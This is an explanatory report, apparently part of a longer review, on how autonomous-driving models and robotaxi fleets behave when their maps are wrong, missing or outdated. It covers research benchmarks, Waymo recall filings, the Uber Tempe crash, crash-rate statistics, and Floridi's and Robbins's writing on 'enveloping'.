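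Wild and colleagues also found that detection accuracy fell much less on real maps when the training changes were more realistic. It fell by 36.0 points between scripted test maps and real ones when a script generated the training changes, but by 3.5 points when people designed them by hand to resemble real changes.

### An ordinary map with missing or misplaced roads

*NavMapFusion* (Monninger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Mercedes-Benz, is the most detailed study of driving software that is given a faulty map. Its model uses six cameras and a standard-definition (SD) map, which shows only road lines, to draw lane dividers, crossings and road edges.

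It uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. In training, the researchers take the true map and blur it with random noise:

- noisy map = √a × true map + √(1 − a) × noise

With a = 0.64, for example, each coordinate is 0.8 times its true value plus 0.6 times a random number. The network learns to estimate and remove this noise. On the road, it starts from pure noise and refines the lines in up to five rounds, guided by the SD map and the camera features. The researchers reason that an outdated road line looks like noise, which the model has learned to suppress.

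On streets not used in training, the model scored 26.6 with a correct SD map, while a similar model without one scored 22.4. Both scores are for an area of 100 by 50 metres, which is harder to map than the usual 60 by 30. The SD map made no difference in the smaller area, but it raised the score by 57 per cent at 150 by 75 metres. The model therefore benefited from the map mostly where its cameras were weakest, which is also where it is least likely to detect a mistake in the map.

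Monninger and colleagues then removed road lines at random during testing. The score fell steadily, and once more than about 70 per cent of the lines were gone, it was lower than with no map input, even though the remaining lines were all correct. The likely reason is that the model had trained only on complete maps, in which a missing line meant that there was no road. A nearly empty map therefore gave it false information that it did not get when it had no map.

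The researchers say that the model can leave out roads its sensors can detect if the SD map lacks them. They show a night scene in which the model omitted a left turn that was missing from the SD map. This example is not strong evidence, because the turn was barely visible and the model without a map missed it too. The test with removed lines is better evidence for the claim.

### Training with gaps and errors

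To try to fix this, the researchers dropped map lines at random during training as well. Some junctions then appear in the camera images but not on the map, and the model is penalized if it fails to draw them. This teaches it that a gap in the map does not prove there is no road.

Dropping too many lines during training gives the model little practice in using a complete map. If a local map has ten lines and each has a 10 per cent chance of being dropped, about a third of training examples still have a complete map. At 30 per cent, fewer than 3 in 100 do. The results fit this reasoning. Training with 30 per cent of lines dropped performed better when many lines were missing, while 20 per cent gave a higher score with a complete map. The researchers judged 10 per cent the best choice over the whole range.

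Lambert and Hays also improved their model by randomly dropping inputs. They blanked out either the whole map or a set of labels for the camera image in half of the training examples, and accuracy on real changes rose by about one point. Blanking out the camera images together with those labels lowered accuracy. The choice of inputs to drop in training affects which input the model relies on.

A map of the wrong place, which a car could load after a serious localisation error, is a worse fault than missing lines. Monninger and colleagues tested maps from random spots, possibly nowhere near a road, and maps from other places where the recording car had driven. They also trained models on data in which 10 per cent of the maps were wrong in one of these ways.

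| Wrong maps in training | Score, correct map | Score, random spot | Score, another real street |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| 10%, random spots | 25.9 | 24.4 | not reported |
| 10%, other real streets | 24.7 | not reported | 24.0 |

The map of another real street did more damage than the random one, presumably because it looked plausible. For example, a car on a straight road could receive a sensible map of a crossroads. Training on such maps removed most of the damage, but it also took away 1.9 of the 4.2 points the correct map had added. After this training, the model scored almost the same with a correct map as with a wrong one, which suggests it had largely stopped using the map.

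Engineers who judge models by their average scores have little reason to accept that trade-off. If the score changes in proportion to the share of wrong maps, the model trained on other real streets has a better average than the ordinary one only when more than about 23 per cent of maps are wrong. Real maps are wrong far less often, so a team that picks the model with the best average will pick the one that fails worst when the map is wrong. To avoid this, the team would have to deliberately give those rare cases extra weight.

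### A map without the answers in it

Shon and colleagues tried to reduce the dependence by changing what the map contains. Their D2HDMap system gets only driving lines, the paths that cars follow along each lane, and not the markings it has to find. On Argoverse 2, the version with a full HD prior fell from 96.2 to 58.4 when they removed the prior, while the version with driving lines fell from 65.7 to 55.5. (These figures come from the paper's table, and its text gives different ones.)

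The smaller drop supports their claim that driving lines create less dependence, although here, as on nuScenes, the HD version scored slightly higher than the driving-line version when both had lost their priors. The HD version's larger drop is a problem because a planner built around a map that scores 96 would suddenly have to work with one that scores 58.

Misplaced driving lines do even more harm to a model that has not trained with position errors. Its nuScenes score fell from 44.8 to 32.2 when the errors were typically one metre, and to 26.0 when they were typically two. Training with such errors recovered 3.8 points at one metre and 5.8 at two, but made no real difference at half a metre (38.8 with it, 39.1 without). A five-degree error in the car's heading, which moves a line 30 metres ahead about 2.6 metres sideways, cut the score to 31.2, or 34.7 with the training.

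Monninger's model tolerated misplacement better. Its score dropped noticeably only when the errors exceeded about a metre, and training with one-metre errors kept it steady up to three metres. The two tests used different areas and scoring thresholds, so the numbers are not directly comparable. One plausible reason for the contrast is that a road line one metre out still shows that there is a road, while a lane line one metre out may run through the wrong part of the lane. Precise maps help more when they are right, but a small shift probably reduces their benefit more.

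Some uses of a map are much less fragile. *Online Navigation Refinement* (2025) describes a model that gives a driver lane-by-lane directions by linking the roads in an SD map to lanes the cameras have already found. When the researchers removed 30 per cent of the map's lines, one of the model's scores fell only from 78.3 to 75.5. Because the lanes come from the cameras, a fault in the map can attach the wrong directions to a lane but cannot remove the lane.

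### Predicting traffic on altered roads

The experiments so far measure how well a system draws the road. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, instead tested how well software predicts the movement of other vehicles, by bending the road ahead of them. They took recorded scenes from Pittsburgh and Miami in which a predictor sees two seconds of a vehicle's movement and forecasts the next three. They then shifted each point of the road ahead sideways:

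- new sideways position = old sideways position + f(distance ahead − 5 metres)

The function f is zero for negative values, so the road behind the vehicle and just ahead of it stays the same. In one example, f at first equals 0.002 times the cube of the distance into the bend, then continues in a straight line. This moves the road sideways by 2 metres in the first 10 metres of the bend and by 8 metres within 20. Other functions produced double bends and ripples.

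The bends had to be drivable, so the researchers slowed any vehicle that was going too fast for the curve. The limit was

- maximum speed = √(μgR)

where μ is the friction of the road (they used 0.7), g is gravity and R is the radius of the tightest part of the curve. For a radius of 30 metres this gives about 14 metres per second, or 52 km/h.

For each scene, Bahari and colleagues searched for the bend that sent the most predicted points off the road. On the original roads, three leading predictors predicted that a vehicle would leave the road in 1 or 2 per cent of scenes. On the altered roads, the rates were 63, 66 and 82 per cent. A simple rule-based program that follows the middle of the lane had a rate of zero, so the bends were passable. They also found real streets that resembled the altered ones, including one in New York where a predictor failed in the same way. Further training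 on altered scenes cut one predictor's off-road rate by about 30 per cent.

The high rates come from the worst bend the search found for each scene. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) repeated the test on newer predictors and averaged over many bends. Bending the roads raised the off-road measure for one predictor, Wayformer, from 2.73 to 8.89 on nuScenes and from 0.68 to 4.16 on Argoverse 2. A training penalty for leaving the road lowered the Argoverse 2 figures to 0.28 on the original roads and 1.69 on the bent ones, but the measure was still about six times as high on the bent roads.

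The predictors in these tests received a correct map of the altered road, so the tests don't show what happens when a map is wrong. The predictors failed because they gave the map too little weight. *Stay on Track* (2023) attributes this to a misleading link between past and future movement. A vehicle that has been going straight usually continues straight, and a predictor that learns this will fail when a bend is coming and the vehicle has not yet begun to turn.

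The usual remedy is to tie predictions more closely to the map. *Path Diffuser* (2025), a study of simulated traffic, guides each predicted path towards candidate paths laid out along the lanes. This kept vehicles on the altered roads better than the methods it was compared with, while a variant of the system often drove them straight on. But a predictor that follows the map closely will also follow a wrong one. The lane-following program that scored a perfect zero in Bahari's test would drive straight into a new traffic island that was missing from its map. No fixed level of reliance on the map solves both problems, so the system needs a way to check whether the map is right.

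Most predictors have no way to do this. *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) points out that they typically treat the map as certain, even when software has just drawn it from noisy sensor data. If that software draws a sharp turn that isn't there, the predicted path can be "confident yet incorrect". *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) gives examples in which an element of a map drawn while driving is missing in one frame and present in the next, and the predicted or planned path changes with it. Neither the argument nor the examples show how often these map errors lead to an unsafe path.

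### Planners in roadworks

Roadworks are a natural test for planners because cones and barriers can send traffic where the map shows no lane. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) rebuilt such scenes from dashcam videos recorded in 17 US cities. They gave planners the positions of nearby vehicles and objects, so that perception errors could not cause failures, along with a map derived from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain. Each planner drove a simulated car through 512 scenes. To do well, it had to keep to the lanes the human driver had used, which could mean crossing a double yellow line.

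| Planner | Type | Score out of 100 | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | learned | 17.7 | 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 24.0 | 51.8% |
| Pluto | learned | 32.7 | 10.5% |
| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 53.0 | 2.2% |
| Pluto with safety rules | hybrid | 57.5 | 4.7% |

(In these runs the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. When they could react to the car, the scores were somewhat higher and the order was the same.)

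Every planner did better when Ghosh and colleagues counted all mapped lanes as permitted, including those closed by roadworks. Pluto, which receives lane centre lines as a guide, improved most. The researchers think these lines help in normal driving but keep the car in its old lane when roadworks require it to leave. PDM-Closed also follows centre lines and showed a similar pattern. Yet these two planners, the ones most closely tied to the lanes, also had the best overall scores. Following the map evidently hindered them in some places but still worked better than what the other learned planners did.

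The low scores reflect more than the harm from an outdated map. The learned planners had trained on other data from a few cities, and the reconstruction placed scenes 3 to 9 metres from their true position, which matters when a planner has to match them to a map. The researchers tried to screen out bad matches by keeping only scenes in which the human driver's path scored above 90 on the same map, with all mapped lanes permitted, but this filter probably also removed some of the roadworks where the map was most wrong. A cleaner test would run each planner through the same roadworks twice, once with the old map and once with a map that showed the temporary lanes.

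Camera-based planners had trouble in these scenes too. Ghosh and colleagues found that an end-to-end model mainly misjudged its sideways position, and that further training on roadworks cut that error by 65 per cent. Leaving out the map removes one source of error, but the model still has to learn what a row of cones means.

### Correct, absent and wrong maps compared

Only two of these studies let us compare all three conditions. Both measured how well a model drew the road on nuScenes streets that were not used in training.

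| Model, without training on faulty maps | Correct | Absent | Wrong | Loss when absent | Loss when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monninger and colleagues, SD map | 26.6 | 22.4 | 17.8 (another street) | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| Shon and colleagues, driving lines | 44.8 | 37.8 | 32.2 (about 1 m out) | 7.0 | 12.6 |

In both cases, a wrong map reduced performance about twice as much as a missing one. But the ratio depends heavily on which map error is tested. With errors of half a metre, Shon's model scored 39.1, slightly better than with no map. The "absent" figure for Monninger's model comes from a similar model that never had a map, so Monninger's model might score differently if its map were removed.

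The most common kind of wrong map is right almost everywhere and out of date at a single crossing or lane. Neither study tested this case, but Wild and colleagues did. The model they tested scored 78.5 on unchanged elements and 14.0 on changed ones, which suggests that this case is hard. But they did not measure how well the model would have drawn the changed elements without the old map, so the low score could be due partly to the model relying too much on the old map and partly to difficult roads.

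Nearly all of these results come from research models using public recordings, often with cameras alone. Robotaxis such as Waymo's also have lidar and radar, far more training data and separate safety checks, and they may cope much better with a bad map. But they also use more precise maps, which could make the loss larger, according to Shon's figures. The studies measured drawn lines, predicted paths and simulated drives, so none gives a crash rate for a real fleet with an outdated map.

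## What do recalls and road incidents show?

In its recall filings, Waymo directly attributes one collision, with a utility pole in Phoenix in May 2024, to a fault in its map. In its 2026 recalls, the company mostly describes cars that either detected a hazard but responded badly or did not recognise it at all.

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must write a "Part 573" report and file it with NHTSA. For a robotaxi, the recall is usually a software update. The form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo entered "NR" (not reported) in the Phoenix report and left the field blank in its 2026 reports on flooded roads and freeway construction. Readers therefore have to infer the cause from the description of the defect and what the company changed.

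### The Phoenix utility pole

On 21 May 2024 a Waymo car with no passengers was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The collision damaged the car but injured nobody. Waymo reported that such a collision could happen if four conditions all held:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
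2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over next to it.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm hitting the object would do. If so, the sensors detected something where the pole stood, but the software treated it as nearly harmless to hit, as it might treat a tall weed. Under the fourth condition, a rubbish bin beside the pole might have prevented the collision, because the car would have steered round the bin.

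The alley had probably not changed since the survey. The filing describes the pole as a permanent object, and part of the remedy was to ensure that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles. This suggests that the edge should have been on the map from the start. The map was incomplete rather than out of date, so more frequent updates would not have helped.

Waymo changed both the software and the map, which the filing lists as separate components of the recalled equipment. Between 29 May and 3 June, the company gave all 672 affected cars software that responds better to poles. It also added the missing road edges to the map, and every car was using the new version by 6 June. The software can now respond to a pole that the mappers missed, and a mapped edge can keep the car away from a pole whose danger the software underestimates. But the filing gives no result for the new software without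 the added edges, so it doesn't show whether the cars still need them.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit (in San Antonio, according to TTNews). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The recall covered all 3,791 of Waymo's driverless cars because any of them might have done the same on a faster road.

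The sensors detected the water, but the software responded wrongly. Slowing down is reasonable for a puddle but not enough for deep water, so the software has to judge the depth even though the water hides the road surface. A detailed map could help if it records the road's height. When the lowest point of the road is 60 cm below the water's edge, the water there is about 60 cm deep. Waymo does not say whether its cars make this calculation.

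On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that restricted driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-related controls and map changes. The map was therefore part of the remedy, although the filing does not attribute the fault to it. The restrictions do not change how a car behaves once it reaches floodwater. If a storm is not forecast, or a road floods unexpectedly, the car has to rely on the same software as the car that kept driving in San Antonio.

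Waymo wrote in May that it was still developing the final remedy. In a letter of 11 May, NHTSA marked the remedy as not supplied and required an amended report describing it (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). Waymo said it was working on further software safeguards.

In November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, up to three feet deep in places, and several Waymo cars stalled, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026), which repeats a local blog. Stopping is safer than driving into deep water, though a stopped car can block the road. The account doesn't have enough detail to show whether the cars stopped by design.

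### Freeway construction zones

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone without recognising the signs, and five more Waymo cars made the same error on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars get information about closures and respond to them. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and recalled 3,871 cars in June.

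The June version of Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two faults, joined by "and/or": the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The two faults call for different fixes. In the first case, the car's cameras may capture a row of cones without the software concluding that the lane is closed. In the second, the software may have recognised the closure and entered it anyway, for example to avoid a lorry drifting across the next lane. Waymo does not break down the seven Bay Area events by fault.

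The filing does not list the map as a cause, so these are not proven map failures. A stored map would normally show the closed lanes as open, and Ghosh and colleagues' simulations suggest that mapped lanes can keep a planner on its old route through roadworks. The map may have contributed, but a car with no HD map could also have made both mistakes.

Waymo's amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted on 2 July, describes the remedy. The new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote helpers do more when a car enters one.

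The software changes improve the car's own driving, while the operational changes give it outside help, such as advance notice of road closures. That notice works like a temporary map and can be wrong in the same ways. If a crew starts an hour early or closes an extra mile of road, the car can detect the difference only with its sensors.

Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. (A local news site, in MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), dates the return to late July, so the company may have brought the service back in stages.)

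By autumn the cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents from November list eight such events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. These presumably include the entry of three cars into a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, which *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates to 5 November. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

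On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. It called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* said the incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions following the May events. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It continued to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

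MyNewsLA reports that, to get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations "within their operational design domain". The DMV therefore treats roadworks as among the conditions the cars are meant to handle, so Waymo cannot easily defend the incursions by arguing that the road had changed.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo described the circumstances as unusual and had no final remedy yet, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). As an interim remedy, it kept the cars off freeways.

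### Temporary instructions from officers and school buses

The other November recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The Waymo car followed the officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from its sensors, and then it evidently started moving. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses. US drivers must generally stop while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus, then drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm.

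In both cases the car responded correctly at first but stopped obeying too early. A more accurate map would not have helped, because a map cannot show an officer's raised hand. The software has to let the officer override the usual rules and remember the instruction when its view is blocked.

Most of the school bus violations came after the software update that Waymo said had solved the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 cars, into whether the remedy had failed. The June freeway remedy had a similar history. A recall filing records what a company changed, but an update designed around past incidents may handle those scenes well and still fail in new ones.

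NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but does not regulate cars, is investigating it too.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

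Waymo explained in its post about the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (December 2025), that its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote helper that it was safe to proceed. The outage produced so many of these requests at once that a backlog built up.

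The cameras and the map may both have worked well here. A map that records a signal at a junction helps the software tell a dark signal from no signal. The failure was in remote help, which the company had sized for smaller outages. Such a system can fail abruptly. If ten helpers can each answer two requests a minute, they can handle 20 in total, so five requests a minute cause no delay. At 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front.

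A single event can confuse a whole fleet at once, and helpers who cope easily with one confused car may not cope with hundreds. Testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal this problem. Waymo said it was giving its cars information about power outages so that they could act more decisively, which should reduce requests for help, but that information also has to be correct and reach the cars.

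California has since added another support of this kind. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes emergency zones that driverless cars may not enter and must leave if already inside. The rules, dated 28 April 2026, also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report more data. In a hearing paper, the California State Assembly (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018. An emergency zone could keep cars out of a blacked-out district if officials draw it quickly and the cars still have a data connection.

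### Uber's crash in Tempe

Assumptions about where people cross the road contributed to the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 28 metres. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber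 had not designed it to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had added to keep false alarms from causing hard braking. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the self-driving system was in control.

That left the safety driver, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers among the contributing factors.

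Uber's system used a stored map that set speed limits and permitted lanes, but the NTSB did not find that the map was wrong. The faulty assumption was a software rule about where pedestrians could be, which even a perfectly accurate map of the crosswalks would not have changed. Uber later removed the one-second delay and updated the software to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks.

### Tesla's system in poor visibility

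A car without an HD map depends even more on a clear view, and Tesla's cars drive mainly by camera. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian in Arizona in November 2023. The agency examined whether the system can detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall and covers about 3.2 million cars.

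The driver was responsible throughout. But a driver who has watched the car handle hundreds of ordinary trips may be slow to take over in sudden glare, and a warning helps only if it comes early enough.

A camera blinded by glare poses the same problem as an outdated map, because software has more trouble detecting a washed-out image than a missing one. Lidar and radar would give the car another way to check what the camera sees, though dense fog and dust can affect lidar too. An open investigation does not establish that the cars have a defect, and four crashes among millions of cars are not enough to calculate a crash rate.

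### What Waymo's injury record can show

Waymo reports that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The figure covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, but chance could not plausibly explain such a gap over that distance. The figure is good evidence that the service causes far fewer injuries than people would if they did the same driving.

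The figure shows very little about closed lanes, floods or blackouts, because these make up a tiny share of the miles. If p is the share of miles in changed conditions, then

- overall crash rate = (1 − p) × rate in ordinary conditions + p × rate in changed conditions

Suppose that human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles everywhere, and that Waymo's cars have 0.72 in ordinary conditions, which is 82 per cent fewer. Suppose also that one mile in 1,000 is in changed conditions. Over 270 million miles, the human drivers would have 1,080 injury crashes. For Waymo's cars, the result depends on the last term like this:

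| Waymo's rate in changed conditions | Expected injury crashes in those conditions | Overall reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Same as its ordinary rate | 0.2 | 82.0% |
| Same as human drivers | 1.1 | 81.9% |
| Ten times the human rate | 10.8 | 81.0% |
| Fifty times the human rate | 54 | 77.0% |

With these invented rates, the headline figure would fall by one percentage point if the cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers in changed conditions. Uncertainty in the human benchmark could easily hide a change that small.

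The measure also counts only crashes with injuries. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the autumn's closed-lane events, so even an analysis covering October and November would have counted none of them. The construction workers were lucky or well protected on those occasions. The DMV acted on the danger to them, which a safety record based on injuries would not show until someone was hurt.

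Operating restrictions also affect the record. When Waymo suspends service in a flood or keeps its cars off freeways, the cars drive no miles there, while people in the same city may still have to. These restrictions protect passengers, and Waymo deserves credit for them. But the resulting average reflects both the cars' driving and staff decisions about when to withdraw them, so it cannot show how the software alone would have performed.

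The number of failures per encounter would be a more useful figure. Waymo gives over half a million rides a week, so it gave nearly three million between 1 October and 9 November, with 11 closed-lane events, but most of those rides probably never came near a closed freeway lane. The failure rate would be about one in 900 if the cars met 10,000 closures, and about one in 45 if they met 500. Waymo has not published how many they met. The post about the power outage comes closer to a failure rate, since it gives the number of dark signals the cars crossed, but it doesn't give how many times a car got stuck at one.

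Even 270 million miles is too short a distance to measure self-driving cars' effect on deaths well. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles of driving, so human drivers would probably have only about three over that distance. A reduction in injury crashes still makes a reduction in deaths likely.

### Why fleets are hard to compare

Public data are not yet sufficient to compare crash rates between companies. Such a comparison should help settle whether cars with detailed maps are safer than cars without them.

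Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and Level 2 systems, but not the miles driven, so anyone calculating a crash rate has to rely on the company's own mileage figure. Tesla's latest mileage total for its robotaxis, for example, may include supervised driving. Tesla also marked the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as confidential in its 2025 reports, so outsiders could count the crashes but not read how they happened.

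Definitions of a relevant crash also differ. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was active within five seconds before the impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule for Level 2 systems uses a 30-second window. If a driver takes over ten seconds before a crash, it counts under NHTSA's rule but not under Tesla's. This ambiguity doesn't arise with driverless cars, because nobody on board can take over.

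The driving also differs. Waymo's record comes from larger service areas and many more miles, while Tesla's robotaxis kept to less busy neighbourhoods in several cities. The drivers in Wayve's London cars, and perhaps the remote helpers of driverless ones, can also prevent crashes that would otherwise appear in the statistics.

Even a well-measured difference in crash rates between Waymo and Tesla would not show what the map contributed, because Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar, different software, different remote support and more years of driverless service. Austin and Miami are the best places for a fairer comparison, since both companies carry passengers there. Researchers would need each company's crashes and miles on the same streets at the same hours, with freeways and supervised trips counted separately. To learn how the cars handle changed roads, they would also need to know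 how many closures, floods and unlit traffic lights each fleet encountered.

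## When is it reasonable to rely on a prepared environment?

It is reasonable to rely on a prepared environment when the operator knows what the machine relies on, the machine can detect a failed support in time and respond safely, and someone is responsible for maintaining the support. Many everyday machines meet these conditions so well that hardly anyone thinks of them as dependent. The conditions are harder to meet for a car with an HD map, because the map describes the street without controlling it.

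### Machines that are safe because people control their surroundings

A train can't steer round an obstacle, and at full speed it often can't stop within the distance its driver can see. Railways make up for this with fences and signals. On many lines, a small electric current runs through the rails of each section of track and holds a relay in place. When a train enters the section, its wheels connect the two rails, the relay drops, and the signal guarding the section turns red. A dead battery and most broken rails also make the relay drop, so they turn the signal red too.

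Lifts and factory robots are designed so that the most likely failures in the environment they rely on stop the machine. A lift normally won't move unless contacts in its doors show that they are shut, and opening the gate in a factory robot's fence stops the robot. An HD map has no such safeguard. When a road crew moves a lane line, the map file stays intact and nothing in it triggers a stop.

Railways also control who may change the track, but a utility company, a storm or a driver who knocks down a sign can change a street. The comparison therefore supports relying on a map only to the extent that someone learns of such changes or the car detects them.

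### Enveloping, from Floridi to Robbins

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, used "enveloping" to mean shaping an environment to suit a machine's limits. The term comes from robotics, where an envelope is the space that a robot can reach. A dishwasher's envelope is a closed box in which water jets can clean plates without recognising them. Factories build larger envelopes around their robots. Floridi argued that enveloping had spread from factories into everyday life without people fully realising it.

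Floridi's argument rests on a distinction between two aims of AI, reproducing the results of intelligent behaviour by other means and producing intelligence itself. He thought that AI had succeeded at the first and failed at the second, and that the successful machines worked because their surroundings suited them. In his view, driverless vehicles were improving because the world around them had become easier for machines of limited ability to handle.

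That explanation fits cars with HD maps fairly well, although their makers prepare a map of the street rather than the street itself. It fits Tesla's and Wayve's cars less well, because they use lane markings and signs that cities provide for human drivers, and much of their progress has come from better models.

Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, turned Floridi's account of why machines succeed into a test of when people should accept them. In response to the demand that AI systems explain their decisions, Robbins argues that a system can remain a black box if people know its training data, inputs, function, possible outputs and the boundaries within which it works. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, passes easily because it can only output a legal move, whatever position it receives. It is harder for a driverless car to pass because it can encounter countless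 combinations of weather, traffic and people, and its outputs can kill someone.

Robbins writes that a complete envelope for driverless cars would require pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers to stay off the roads, signs and lane lines to send signals to the cars, and the cars to be unable to leave the zone. He concludes that using a machine is unethical if its envelope is too difficult to build, because people would be using it either without knowing enough to prevent harm, or knowing that it will cause harm because the envelope is too expensive.

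This conclusion now looks too strong. Waymo's cars share ordinary streets with pedestrians and human drivers, and they have injury crashes far less often than people do. Waiting for cleared streets would have meant more injuries. Robbins accepts that a robot that decides which hospital patients to treat first might likewise do less harm than people, but says this would be next to impossible to establish, especially before anyone used it. Car companies can gather some evidence of safety by testing with a person at the wheel, though little of it will concern rare changes to the road.

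EU law instead uses a comparative test. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. A driverless service can pass this test overall and still have a specific danger that its operator could have removed, so Robbins's list of things to know remains useful.

Robbins also asks what counts as the machine, since a car contains many algorithms. He answers that passengers should judge the car as a whole, because they experience its turns and braking, while the carmaker has to understand each component as well. A company therefore needs to do more than document its map. It could know the source and accuracy of every lane line and still not know what the car does when one of them is wrong.

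### Arguments against reliance, and replies to them

One objection to relying on a detailed map is that streets change, often without notice. CEDR, the association of European road authorities, distinguishes planned from unplanned departures from an operational design domain, and departures at a fixed place from those whose location varies. A company can mark the end of a motorway in its map years ahead, but not a moving storm. Every driver faces change, and a car without an HD map also has to detect a new traffic island. But an outdated map can also mislead the car. The objection is therefore strongest where the software gives the map priority over its sensors, and much weaker where it uses the map as a hint and checks it against them.

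Upkeep can also lapse. A robotaxi company owns its cars and usually controls the map, so it can withdraw the cars if it stops updating the map. A carmaker that sells a car to a private owner may lose interest in the map, or go bankrupt, long before the car wears out. One remedy is to give each piece of the map an expiry date, after which the car treats the street as unmapped. The owner would then notice the lapse as a loss of service. An expiry date limits how old a map the car will use, but even a recent map can be wrong if a kerb has moved since the last update.

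A good safety record inside a boundary also creates pressure to expand it. Ten million safe miles on city streets are persuasive to investors and officials, even though they provide little evidence about safety on freeways. The company can resist this pressure by requiring separate evidence for each new type of road or weather. A company or regulator can also shrink the boundary, as Waymo did within a day of its flooded-road incident and California did with its freeway order. But the incentives work against withdrawing a service, because the company loses money at once, while nobody can count the crashes that were avoided.

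Finally, keeping the world suitable may burden other people. Floridi warned that people could be forced to adjust to technologies that wouldn't work otherwise. He would tolerate this if the adjustment didn't matter much, or if it was needed only until a better design came along. Robbins fears that people who can't afford driverless cars would be left with crumbling roads while public money went into infrastructure for machines.

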